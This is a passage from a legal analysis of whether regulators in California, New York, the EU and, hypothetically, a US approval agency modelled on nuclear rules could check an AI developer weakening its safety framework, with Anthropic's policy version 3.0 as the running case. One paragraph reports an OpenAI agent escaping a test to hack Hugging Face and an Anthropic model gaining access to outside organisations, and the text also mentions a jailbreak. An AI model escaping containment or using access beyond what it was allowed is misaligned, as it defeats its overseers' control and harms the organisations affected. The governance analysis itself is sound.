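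I expect the companies to win this argument unless a compliance framework is so empty that it looks like a way of evading the Act. The Act requires a developer to publish "a" framework covering the ten subjects, and penalises it for failing to comply with "its own frontier AI framework". That phrase most naturally means the one document the developer published to meet the requirement. Courts are also often reluctant to read a law broadly when it imposes penalties, and developers might publish less if every safety document were binding.

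The ban on misleading statements is more promising for a regulator because it covers any statement about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. If Anthropic told the public that it was following its voluntary policy when it wasn't, it could owe a penalty even if the policy did not bind it. But an honest description of what Anthropic plans to do does not become false when it later changes the policy.

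Cross-references between the documents also weaken the separation. OpenAI's statutory framework refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on how OpenAI approves releases. Anthropic revised a threshold in its compliance framework on 24 July 2026 "to align with updates to" version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy. If that is the whole justification, readers must look in the voluntary policy for the actual reason, and a false reason there could make the statutory justification misleading too.

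### New York's version

New York came closer to setting a substantive safety standard. The RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed the attorney general to seek an injunction. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that Hochul signed it on condition that lawmakers amend it. On 27 March 2026 she signed a replacement that was modelled on California's law and dropped both provisions.

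The New York State Senate's amended text, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's modification rule almost word for word. A large developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the modified framework and a justification within thirty days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The earlier version allowed $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amended Act creates no right for private parties to sue.

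New York's law could be somewhat stricter than California's for two reasons. New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it, so a vague framework is easier to challenge in New York. New York is also setting up an office with rulemaking power within its Department of Financial Services. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the department has regulated cybersecurity for almost a decade and may want a similar role in AI.

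The office could use its rules to close some of the gaps in California's law. It has express authority to consider further reporting and publication requirements, such as requiring developers to send it their frameworks. It might define "material modification", or require a marked copy showing every edit. It could perhaps require notice before a change takes effect, though a developer might object that this conflicts with the statute's thirty-day period. A rule letting the office refuse a change would go much further, and nothing in the Act seems to authorise one.

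From 2027, large developers must have a current disclosure statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, and the office can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file or correct one. The requirement resembles a licence, but the Act does not provide for refusing a statement because the developer's safety framework is too weak.

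Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law covering safety frameworks and incident reports. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares it with California's and New York's laws. The federal government may challenge any such state law.

### Version 3.0 under the two laws

When Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026, SB 53 had been in force for eight weeks. Anthropic read the Act as not applying to the change, because the document the Act required was its compliance framework, not the policy. If a court disagreed, Anthropic would have had until 26 March to publish the new text and a justification. It published both with the new version, and its argument about competitors is plainly a justification, even if it is unconvincing.

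California's strongest complaint would be that Anthropic justified the revision as a whole but never mentioned 27 of the material changes that Zhu found in it. A court would probably find a single violation, for one inadequate document, with a maximum penalty of $1 million. Even if it treated each unmentioned change as a separate violation, the maximum would be $27 million, about 0.04% of the $65 billion Anthropic raised three months after the revision.

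The attorney general would have a stronger case against the 2 March revision of the compliance framework. Anthropic accepts that framework as binding, and the revision changed every risk tier, which is hard to call immaterial. Anthropic had until 1 April to publish a justification. If it gave no more than the sentence in its changelog, the attorney general could at least ask a court whether that was enough. Winning would bring a penalty and perhaps a fuller explanation, but it would not restore the old tiers.

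New York cannot penalise either change because its law was not yet in force. If Anthropic removed a safeguard from its compliance framework on 1 February 2027, both states would require it to publish the new text and its reasons by 3 March. If it published nothing, it could owe up to $1 million in California and up to another $1 million in New York for a first violation. If it published both on time and explained the change honestly, it would owe nothing in either state, even if the framework were much weaker.

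## Can the European Commission reject a change?

The European Commission, which enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, has no power to reject a change to a safety framework. But unlike officials in California and New York, it can assess whether a developer's models are still safe enough under the new framework and demand stronger safeguards if they are not. A company that drops a safeguard the Act requires cannot defend itself by showing that its board was entitled to drop it.

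### What the AI Act requires

A general-purpose model can perform a wide range of tasks, and other businesses can build it into their products. The Act's strictest rules for these models cover those with "systemic risk", meaning that they are capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, has systemic risk. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, in a marked-up copy of the law, that the Act applies to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

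Under Article 55 of the Act, the provider of such a model must test it, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market that day have until August 2027 to comply.

The Act itself requires companies to mitigate risk, whereas SB 53 requires them to follow their own frameworks. A developer that follows its framework can therefore still break the Act if the framework allows it to release a model with too little protection. But "mitigate" and "adequate" are vague, and a company that has loosened a safeguard will say that what remains is adequate.

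### The Code of Practice and its rules on updates

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted with the Commission's support, turns these duties into more detailed commitments. Signing is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

That chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) requires each signatory to have a safety framework and to review it at least every twelve months, or sooner if the signatory has reason to think it is no longer adequate, for instance after a serious incident. Every update needs a changelog describing how and why the framework changed. The signatory must also give the update to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises AI, within five business days of confirming it, whereas California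 allows 30 days for publication.

These rules require companies only to notify the AI Office, which receives the new text after the company has adopted it. The company need not wait for a reply. The public may see less than the AI Office does, because the Code requires companies to publish only a summary, and only where necessary to deal with systemic risk. Zhu complains that a changelog can omit particular changes. This matters less to the AI Office, which has both full versions and can compare them, than to outsiders who have only the company's summary.

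The Code also requires the content of an updated framework to be at least state of the art, which it defines by the forefront of research and governance, not by what most companies do. Signatories also promise not to proceed with a model unless they have judged its systemic risk acceptable. Each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and can loosen them, but the Commission, unlike California's attorney general, could argue that the looser criteria have fallen behind the state of the art.

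Breaking the Code is not in itself a breach of the Act. The European Commission (2025) says providers can rely on the safety chapter to comply with their obligations, but the Code does not guarantee compliance. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amending law of July 2026, says such codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption of conformity. A developer that hasn't signed must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

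### From a question to a recall

If the Commission dislikes a new framework, it will probably begin with a request for information. It can ask why the company removed a safeguard, what has replaced it and what the company's tests showed. A company that gives false or incomplete answers risks a fine for that alone.

*Article 92* then lets the AI Office evaluate the model if the company's information is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. In July 2026 the Commission set out the details of these evaluations in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*. Evaluators may get access to the model's weights and source code, and up to the full access the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the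 company turn off any logging that would record what the evaluators do.

Before it asks for access to a model or requests any measures, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue", a formal conversation with the company about its tests and safeguards. Much of the bargaining over a weakened framework would probably happen there.

Under *Article 93*, the Commission can then request that the company mitigate a risk, if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk at EU level. It can also request that the company restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model.

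Article 93 lets the Commission ask a company to take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which mostly concern documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative in the EU. It does not mention Article 55, which contains the safety duties. A company could therefore argue that the Commission must evaluate a model and find a serious concern before it can request a stronger safeguard. If that is right, the Commission would need evidence about a particular model, and a weaker framework would not be enough by itself.

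Finally, *Article 101* allows the Commission to fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €30 billion could owe up to €900 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California. The Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, send it the preliminary findings, and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, and each request for information restarts that period, up to a limit of about ten years.

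The implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings for a fine. It can keep a model off the market if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and it preliminarily finds that the company has broken the Act. This is the closest the Commission comes to a veto, but it applies to a model, not a framework. A provider would probably challenge the power itself, because the Act authorised the Commission to write detailed rules only on evaluations and the procedure for fines, and does not expressly provide for interim measures against these models.

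The Commission can use any of these powers without ruling on whether the change to the framework was valid. Suppose a developer deletes its commitment to protect its model weights against state hackers, and the Commission then requests that level of protection for a particular model. The deletion stands, but the developer must provide the protection or risk a fine.

### Turning an offer into an obligation

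During a structured dialogue, a company may offer commitments to address the risk. Article 93(3) lets the Commission make those commitments binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action. The company avoids a finding that it broke the law, and the Commission secures the commitments without having to prove a violation.

Article 93(3) is the most useful provision in the Act for making a safety promise last, because a binding commitment would still apply after the developer changed its framework. If Anthropic were bound by a commitment to keep a certain security standard for its models in Europe, it would have to keep that standard even if its board rewrote the Responsible Scaling Policy the next day. However, the Commission cannot impose a commitment that the developer has not offered. The provision also covers only "mitigation measures", so a promise to give 90 days'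 notice of changes to the framework might not qualify.

The penalty for breaking such a commitment is not entirely clear. The Commission can reopen a closed fining case, and it can fine a company that fails to comply with "a measure requested under Article 93". But a company could argue that it volunteered the commitment, so nobody "requested" it. The July 2026 amendments avoided this problem in separate rules for AI systems, the finished products that companies build on models. Those rules expressly provide for fines when a company breaks a binding commitment, and for daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover or income. The legislators did not add this wording to the rules for models.

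### What Alrosa and Canal+ add

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares Article 93(3) to the EU competition law procedure under which the Commission has accepted binding commitments since 2004. In 2013 the Commission fined Microsoft €561 million for breaking its commitment to offer users a choice of web browsers. No court has yet interpreted Article 93(3), so judges would probably look to the competition cases.

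*Commission v Alrosa* (2010) concerned an agreement by the diamond company De Beers to buy rough diamonds worth $800 million a year from Alrosa, its main Russian competitor. The Commission feared that this would strengthen De Beers's hold on the market. De Beers offered to reduce its purchases in stages and stop them altogether from 2009, and the Commission made the offer binding. Alrosa, which was losing its biggest customer, persuaded the EU's General Court that a complete ban went further than necessary.

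The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, reversed that ruling. When the Commission imposes a remedy itself, it must choose the least burdensome one that works, but when a company offers commitments, the Commission need only check that they meet its concerns and that the company has not offered milder ones that would do so equally well. It must also consider the interests of others. Judges will intervene only if the Commission's assessment is manifestly wrong. The court added that when companies offer commitments, they knowingly accept that these may go beyond what the Commission could have ordered.

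If the same approach applies to the AI Act, a developer that offers to keep a safeguard will find it hard to complain later that it promised too much. The Commission could also accept a stricter commitment than it could have demanded, which would help it fill the gaps in Article 93. Developers' lawyers know this and may advise their clients to offer as little as possible.

In *Groupe Canal+ v Commission* (2020), the Court of Justice limited the Commission's power to accept a company's commitments when they affect another company's contractual rights. Paramount had licensed films to European broadcasters country by country, under contracts that stopped each broadcaster from serving viewers elsewhere. The Commission objected to these clauses in Paramount's contracts with Sky, a British broadcaster. Paramount committed to stop honouring such clauses throughout the European Economic Area, including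 in its contract with the French broadcaster Canal+, which had paid for exclusive rights in France. The Court annulled the Commission's decision accepting this commitment because it made Canal+'s contractual rights meaningless without Canal+'s consent. The Commission could not leave Canal+ to sue Paramount in a national court, because a national court may not contradict a Commission decision.

A business customer of an AI developer might make a similar argument. If a cloud company had a contract for access to every new Claude model on release day, and Anthropic committed to keep its most capable models off the European market for six months, the cloud company could cite *Canal+*. Its case would be weaker if the contract allowed for delays on safety grounds, as a careful developer's contract would. The ruling doesn't help people who simply preferred the old framework, because they have no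 contractual right for the Commission to respect. Competition law requires the Commission to publish a summary of proposed commitments and invite comments, but Article 93 does not.

### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026 (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). The July amendments (the Digital Omnibus) delayed other parts of the Act but left these powers and the safety duties unchanged. They also ended the Commission's option of formally approving a code of practice by legislation, and it now publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, puts the new enforcement team at 38 people, a small number for supervising every major AI company in the world.

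The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Safety frameworks cover these subjects, but she did not mention changes to the frameworks.

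In October Virkkunen said that OpenAI and Anthropic had received information requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relies on a Euronews report, links the requests to the summer's incidents, in which an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. The companies had provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One reason for doubt is that Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the OpenAI agent had escaped from a test.

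Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier threatened to go further on 11 September, saying that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). This slightly overstates the Commission's power under Article 93, which lets it request that a company take these steps and fine the company for refusing. By early December, the Commission did not appear to have announced a model evaluation, a request for measures, a binding commitment or a fine under these rules.

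### How a developer can fight back

A company can challenge any Commission decision under the Act in the EU courts, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* sets out. It has two months to bring an action for annulment in the General Court and can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. It might argue that the Commission exceeded its powers, denied it a fair hearing, or demanded more than was necessary. Judges check the facts and the law closely but usually give the Commission some latitude on complex technical questions, such as how dangerous a model is. They give it no such latitude on the size of a fine, and can cancel, reduce or increase the fine themselves.

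Suing over a Commission decision does not suspend it, so a company that wanted to keep selling a model during the case would have to ask the court for a temporary order. It would have to show that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm, and lost sales alone are rarely enough.

Critics of a weakened framework have much less access to the courts. They can submit evidence through the AI Office's complaint tool, but they can't make the Office act. To challenge a Commission decision addressed to someone else, they would generally have to show that it concerned them directly and individually, a test that campaign groups usually fail.

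### A change like version 3.0 in Europe

When Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, the Commission could not yet enforce these rules, and it probably still cannot penalise conduct from before August. Suppose Anthropic, which has signed the Code, makes a similar change on Monday 1 February 2027 to the framework it supplies to the AI Office. It would have to deliver the new text by 8 February, with a changelog explaining how and why the text changed. If the changelog left out as much as Anthropic's explanation of version 3.0 did, the AI Office could treat that as a failure to follow the Code and begin questioning Anthropic.

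The Commission would find it hard to challenge the removal of the pause promise, because the models already on sale would keep their protections. It could argue that a framework without such a promise is no longer state of the art, but Anthropic would reply that it still assesses each model before release and mitigates the risks it finds.

The Commission would be in a stronger position when Anthropic released a more capable model with weaker security than the old policy required. It could evaluate the model and, if it found a serious concern, ask Anthropic to add the missing security or withdraw the model from the European market. Anthropic might then offer to restore some of the old safeguards, and the Commission could make that offer binding.

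The Commission probably couldn't restore the promise to pause training. Anthropic would rely on the exclusion for development before a model reaches the market. The Commission could contest this, because Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's development, and its 2025 guidelines treat the duties as starting with the main training run. But the strongest measures in Article 93 concern a model's availability in Europe, so a company willing to give up European sales could continue training in California.

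A developer that has not signed the Code could make the same change without sending the AI Office a changelog or meeting the five-day deadline, so the AI Office might learn of the change from the company's website. The developer has the same safety duties as Anthropic and faces the same maximum fine. But it has to show by its own methods that its safeguards are adequate, and it cannot point to commitments under the Code when the Commission sets a fine. The Commission also warns in its guidelines that companies outside the Code should expect more requests for information and for access to their models.

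## How would a power to approve changes work, and how would courts review it?

US courts regularly overturn decisions that a government agency had the power to make, because judges can examine the agency's reasons as well as its authority. Critics of version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy might want a judge to examine Anthropic's reasons too, but this kind of review applies to public bodies, so it would help them only if a regulator had to approve the change. No American regulator has the power to approve changes to AI developers' safety frameworks, though the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had a version of that power over reactor operators for decades.

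### Why a court can't review the developer directly

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 lets a person harmed by a federal agency's action ask a court to set it aside if it was unlawful or "arbitrary", roughly meaning that the agency had no adequate reason for it. The Act defines an agency as an authority of the United States government. A private company doesn't become an agency by doing important work or selling to the government, so Anthropic's board does not have to justify its decisions under the Act.

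When English judges decide whether they can review a body's decisions, they consider what the body does as well as where its power comes from. In *R v Panel on Take-overs and Mergers, ex parte Datafin* (1987), Datafin, a company bidding for a printing business, complained that a rival bidder had broken the City of London's takeover code. The panel that ran the code, a private association with no statutory powers and no contract with the bidders, rejected the complaint. The Court of Appeal held that judges could review the panel's decisions because it performed a public function and the government had designed its own regulation to rely on it. Datafin still lost, because the panel had done nothing unlawful.

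The same court set a limit in *R v Disciplinary Committee of the Jockey Club, ex parte Aga Khan* (1993). The Jockey Club, which then regulated British horse racing, had disqualified the Aga Khan's filly from the 1989 Oaks after her urine tested positive for a banned substance. The court refused to review the decision. Anyone who entered a horse agreed to the Club's rules, so its power rested on consent, and the Aga Khan could sue for breach of contract instead. One judge refused review even though he accepted that the government would probably have had to create a racing regulator if the Club had not existed.

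A developer that changes its safety framework is less likely to be subject to judicial review under *Datafin* than the Jockey Club was, because it is making rules only for itself. Courts might review its changes if ministers adopted its framework as the standard for the whole industry, which no government has done. A revision would then change the rules for its rivals too, whether or not they agreed to it.

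### How a nuclear operator changes its own rules

A reactor operator, like an AI developer, writes many of its own safety documents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews them before it licenses the plant. Afterwards the operator can make some changes on its own but needs the NRC's permission for others. The rules on emergency plans are the closest model for a safety framework, since emergency plans and safety frameworks both describe what a company will do when something becomes dangerous.

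These rules are in section 50.54(q) of the nuclear regulations, available online in the eCFR. Before changing its emergency plan without NRC approval, an operator must write an analysis showing that the revised plan still meets the NRC's general requirements and that the change does not reduce the plan's effectiveness. A change reduces effectiveness if it leaves the operator less able to do something necessary in a radiological emergency. If the change meets both conditions, the operator can adopt it at once but must report it within 30 days, with a summary of the analysis.

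If the change reduces the plan's effectiveness, the operator must get approval before making it. The application must include every affected page, the reason for the change, and why the operator thinks the revised plan will still meet the requirements. If the NRC refuses, the operator has to revise the request or drop it.

In *Changes to 10 CFR 50.54(q) for Emergency Plans*, a slide presentation for operators of research reactors, NRC project manager Adams explains that the freedom to change a plan without approval was meant for minor edits, such as new telephone numbers and job titles. Changes that might reduce a plan's effectiveness include cutting the size of a shift, slowing the response, or deleting an alarm level, so that nobody would declare an emergency. Adams says there are two tests because the general requirements are broad, and an operator may have had to promise extra measures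 to deal with problems at its own site. The second test protects those promises. California's SB 53 has no such test, so a developer can drop any promise that goes beyond the statutory minimum.

Under section 50.59 (eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*), the operator needs a licence amendment for a change to the plant or its procedures if the change meets any one of eight tests.

| The change would... | A possible equivalent for an AI developer |
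| --- | --- |
| make an accident, or a failure of safety equipment, more than minimally more likely | Fewer checks on employees who can copy model weights |
| make the consequences of an accident or failure more than minimally worse | Slower withdrawal of a model that criminals are misusing |
| create the possibility of a new type of accident, or of an equipment failure with a new result | Letting a model run training experiments unsupervised for the first time |
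| exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material | Raising the capability threshold that triggers stronger safeguards |
| depart from the method of analysis that supports the plant's safety case | Replacing a test of weapons knowledge with one that gives less cautious results |

A benefit under one test does not offset a problem under another. A change that makes one accident much less likely still needs approval if it makes another more than minimally more likely. If the change meets none of the tests, the operator keeps a written evaluation explaining why and sends the NRC a summary at least every two years.

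### Version 3.0 under nuclear-style rules

Suppose a US statute had applied the emergency plan rule to safety frameworks in February 2026. Anthropic would first have asked whether version 3.0 of its framework still met the legal minimum. If the minimum had been a list of subjects to cover, like California's, version 3.0 probably would have met it.

Anthropic would then have had to show that no change made it less able to prevent or contain a catastrophe. Dropping the promise to pause training would almost certainly have failed this test. An emergency plan covers events that have not happened yet, so an operator can't drop its evacuation arrangements just because it has never had to evacuate anyone. For the same reason, it would probably not have been enough for Anthropic to say that it kept every protection already in place.

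Anthropic would therefore have had to apply for approval, giving its argument about competitors as the reason for the change. The NRC does not ask whether other operators have worse plans, so Congress would have to decide whether an AI regulator could accept that reason. A regulator that did accept it would probably ask for evidence that rivals were about to overtake a paused Anthropic, and Anthropic had conceded that this had not yet happened. If the regulator supervised the rivals too, it could hold them to the same rule, which would remove much of Anthropic's reason for dropping the promise.

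Most of the other 85 material changes that Zhu counted would have needed at least a written analysis. Anthropic could have made the harmless ones immediately, but it would have had to submit the pages containing changes that weakened its commitments, including changes it did not mention in its public explanation.

The rule would have mattered more in May 2025, when Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard shortly before activating it. Anthropic would have had to meet the old standard, wait for permission, or delay the model. But the rule might also have delayed Anthropic's sensible decision in October 2024 to run full tests every six months instead of every three, because testing less often arguably makes a company slower to notice danger.

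A developer can also become less safe without editing its commitments. Adams gives the example of a plant whose plan relies on a volunteer fire department that later disbands. The operator has not changed its plan, so it does not need approval under the change rule, but it still violates a separate duty to "follow and maintain the effectiveness" of the plan. An AI statute would need a similar duty, or a developer could let its safeguards decay without needing the regulator's approval.

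In an emergency, the nuclear rules also let a company depart from its licence without waiting for the NRC's approval, if the departure is immediately necessary to protect the public and the company sees no adequate alternative that the licence allows. A licensed senior operator must approve the departure. If the NRC finds that a plant's emergency preparations are inadequate and the company does not correct them within four months, the NRC decides whether to shut the plant down.

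The NRC now thinks that some of its controls are too strict. It believes that some changes it had to review during the construction of two reactors at Vogtle, in Georgia, may not have been important to safety. In July 2026 it proposed rules that, according to its chairman, would remove "rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism" (NRC (2026)). Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* explains that operators could use estimates of accident probability to show that a change doesn't need approval. An AI regulator would find it harder to relax its rules in this way, because nobody can yet estimate the probability of losing control of a model nearly as confidently as engineers can estimate the probability of damage to a reactor core.

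### What OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed

In June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for federal regulation. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would eventually require the most capable models to be evaluated by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, before release. CAISI would recommend safeguards but would have no power "to approve or block deployments". The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide whether to release the model. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

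In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) points out that an evaluator is a weak check if it cannot withhold permission. Khan adds that the deadline rule would weaken the system most when CAISI was busiest, and suggests giving CAISI a limited extension instead.

Anthropic (2026) goes further in its Advanced AI Framework, though it presents the power to block models as a set of options and says governments could start with something lighter. An agency would look for four violations:

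- The developer has not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
- The outside evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's own assessment or the outside evaluation found that its models pose a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrected the violation, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. To prevent overreach, Congress could forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of risk and require it to ask a court for every remedy.

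Neither Anthropic's plan nor OpenAI's would require a developer to get approval for changes to its safety framework. Anthropic's plan would require the framework to describe how the developer modifies it. It would also require a report when a developer releases a model with materially weaker safeguards than an earlier model of similar or greater capability. The public would learn about some weakened safeguards this way, but only at release. OpenAI's plan would require an annual audit of whether the developer follows its framework, whatever the framework then contains.

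If either plan had been law in February 2026, Anthropic could have adopted version 3.0 without anyone's approval. Under Anthropic's own plan, an agency might have blocked a later model if an evaluator had found it too dangerous. But both plans concern the release of models, and the promise Anthropic dropped was about training them.

### The bills in Congress

Congress has considered several ways to stop a dangerous model, but the federal government has no process for approving policy changes. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a July proposal to let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a duty of care for AI companies. The commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent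 harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

A commerce secretary with those powers could ask what had replaced a deleted safeguard and block a model if the answer was unsatisfactory. That resembles the European Commission's position more than the NRC's, because the developer would not need permission for the change itself.

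The Ban Superintelligence Act comes closest to a licensing system. Developers would need a permit from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence to work on "advanced" AI, and the department could adjust that definition as the technology improved (Wilkins 2026, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*). The worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years. If the department could attach conditions to permits, it might require a developer to keep its safety framework unless the department approved a change. Congress does not appear to have passed any of these bills by early December 2026.

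The government has already forced a company to withdraw models without using any of these laws. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had ordered it, under export controls, to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic disabled the models for every customer (Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*). The company said the government was worried about a jailbreak, and disputed that a narrow jailbreak justified recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. Congress has exempted most decisions under the main export control statute from review under the Administrative Procedure Act. If the order relied on that statute, Anthropic had fewer grounds to challenge it than a nuclear operator would have to challenge a refusal by the NRC.

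### How a court would review a refusal

Suppose Congress creates an agency with approval power, and the agency refuses to let Anthropic drop the promise to pause. Anthropic could argue that the statute does not cover promises about training. Until 2024, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v Raimondo*, the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. Congress can still leave a judgment to the agency, for example by letting it reject "unreasonable" reductions in safety. The court then checks only that the agency stayed within the limits Congress set.

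An agency could not safely infer the power to approve changes from a general statute, because courts expect Congress to speak clearly when it gives an agency power over a question of great economic and political importance. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) therefore conclude that an approval system needs new legislation. They also recommend that lawmakers specify what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins, so that it is clear what the agency can take away.

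If the statute covered the promise, Anthropic could challenge the agency's reasons in court. The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v State Farm* (1983). The Reagan administration had cancelled a rule requiring cars to have either airbags or automatic seat belts, reasoning that manufacturers would fit belts that drivers could easily detach. The Supreme Court held the decision arbitrary because the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone. Under *State Farm*, an agency must look at the relevant evidence, consider the important aspects of the problem and connect the facts to its choice. Critics of version 3.0 would like this kind of ruling, in which a court rejects a weaker safety policy because of the reasons given for it, but the policy in *State Farm* belonged to a government agency.

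The hypothetical agency would probably win in court if it explained why a pause was still feasible and responded to the argument about competitors. Courts are especially reluctant to overrule an agency's predictions when the science is uncertain, as the Supreme Court held in a 1983 case about nuclear waste.

### How a court would review an approval

If the agency approved the change, critics with standing could bring the same kind of challenge against the approval, but most members of the public would lack standing. The Atomic Energy Act partly addresses this by entitling anyone whose interests may be affected by a licence amendment to ask the NRC for a hearing, and an AI statute could do the same.

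An agency may change its policy. In *FCC v Fox Television Stations* (2009), the broadcasting regulator had decided to punish broadcasters for isolated swearwords, which it used to tolerate. The Supreme Court held that an agency needs good reasons for a new policy but does not have to prove that the new policy is better than the old one. The agency must explain more if the new policy contradicts its earlier findings of fact, or if people have relied heavily on the old one. If an AI agency found in January that developers could safely pause, and in June approved the removal of the promise to pause, it would have to explain what had changed.

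Before an agency changes a policy, it has to weigh the interests of people who have relied on it, but it does not have to put those interests first. In *Department of Homeland Security v Regents of the University of California* (2020), the Supreme Court set aside the department's decision to end a programme that let about 700,000 people who came to the US as children live and work there. It did so partly because the department had not considered how those people had built their lives around the programme. An AI agency that withdrew its approval of a looser framework would similarly have to consider a developer that had spent billions of dollars on a training run because of that approval. Customers who had built products on the old safeguards could ask for the same consideration before the agency approved weaker ones.

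An agency that does nothing is much harder to challenge. In *Heckler v Chaney* (1985), prisoners on death row asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of unapproved drugs in lethal injections. The Supreme Court held that judges generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. If a developer weakened its framework without seeking approval, and the agency ignored the violation, critics would probably have no remedy.

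A deadline in the statute would help, because courts can order an agency to take a specific step that the law requires. But Congress would have to specify carefully what happens if the agency misses the deadline. In 2014 the federal energy regulator split two to two over the results of an electricity auction, and the results took effect automatically. A federal appeals court held that there was no decision for it to review, and Congress later changed the law. If a weaker safety framework took effect whenever the agency was late, critics could likewise have no decision to challenge in court.

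### Sending a decision back

A court that finds an agency's reasons inadequate usually cancels the decision and sends it back, and the agency may reach the same result with better reasons. After *State Farm*, the government issued a new rule on airbags and automatic belts. If a court cancelled an agency's refusal to let Anthropic drop its promise to pause, Anthropic would still need the agency's approval, because the court would not decide whether pausing was wise.

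Cancelling an approval would have a more lasting effect than voiding a board's decision. The old framework would come back into force, and the board could not readopt the new one at its next meeting, because it would need a fresh approval. However, judges sometimes leave a flawed decision in force while the agency corrects its reasons, especially if cancelling it would cause disruption. A judge would decide more under the version of Anthropic's plan that requires the agency to sue, because the judge would rule on whether a violation had occurred and what the remedy should be.

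### Is approval worth having?

The best reason for requiring approval is that a regulator could intervene before the company trains a model under a weaker framework. The Commission and the state attorneys general generally have to wait for a dangerous model, a false statement or a breach. The company would also have to explain the change before making it, when a refusal would be less disruptive. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups made a broader argument to the Senate, that the government should set the safety standards because AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules". A developer could not then lower the standards by amending its own policy.

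Requiring approval would delay changes, and Mark and Scher warn that administrative procedure may be too slow for AI. Anthropic amended version 3.0 four times between April and July 2026, so a regulator that took six months over each application would have been considering several versions at once. The nuclear rules reduce this problem by letting harmless changes through, but the regulator still needs people who can recognise a harmful one. Khan notes that most people with this expertise work for the companies, and that a draft House bill implies funding of only about $100 million a year for CAISI. A regulator that hires from the developers and designs its tests with them may come to see safety as they do.

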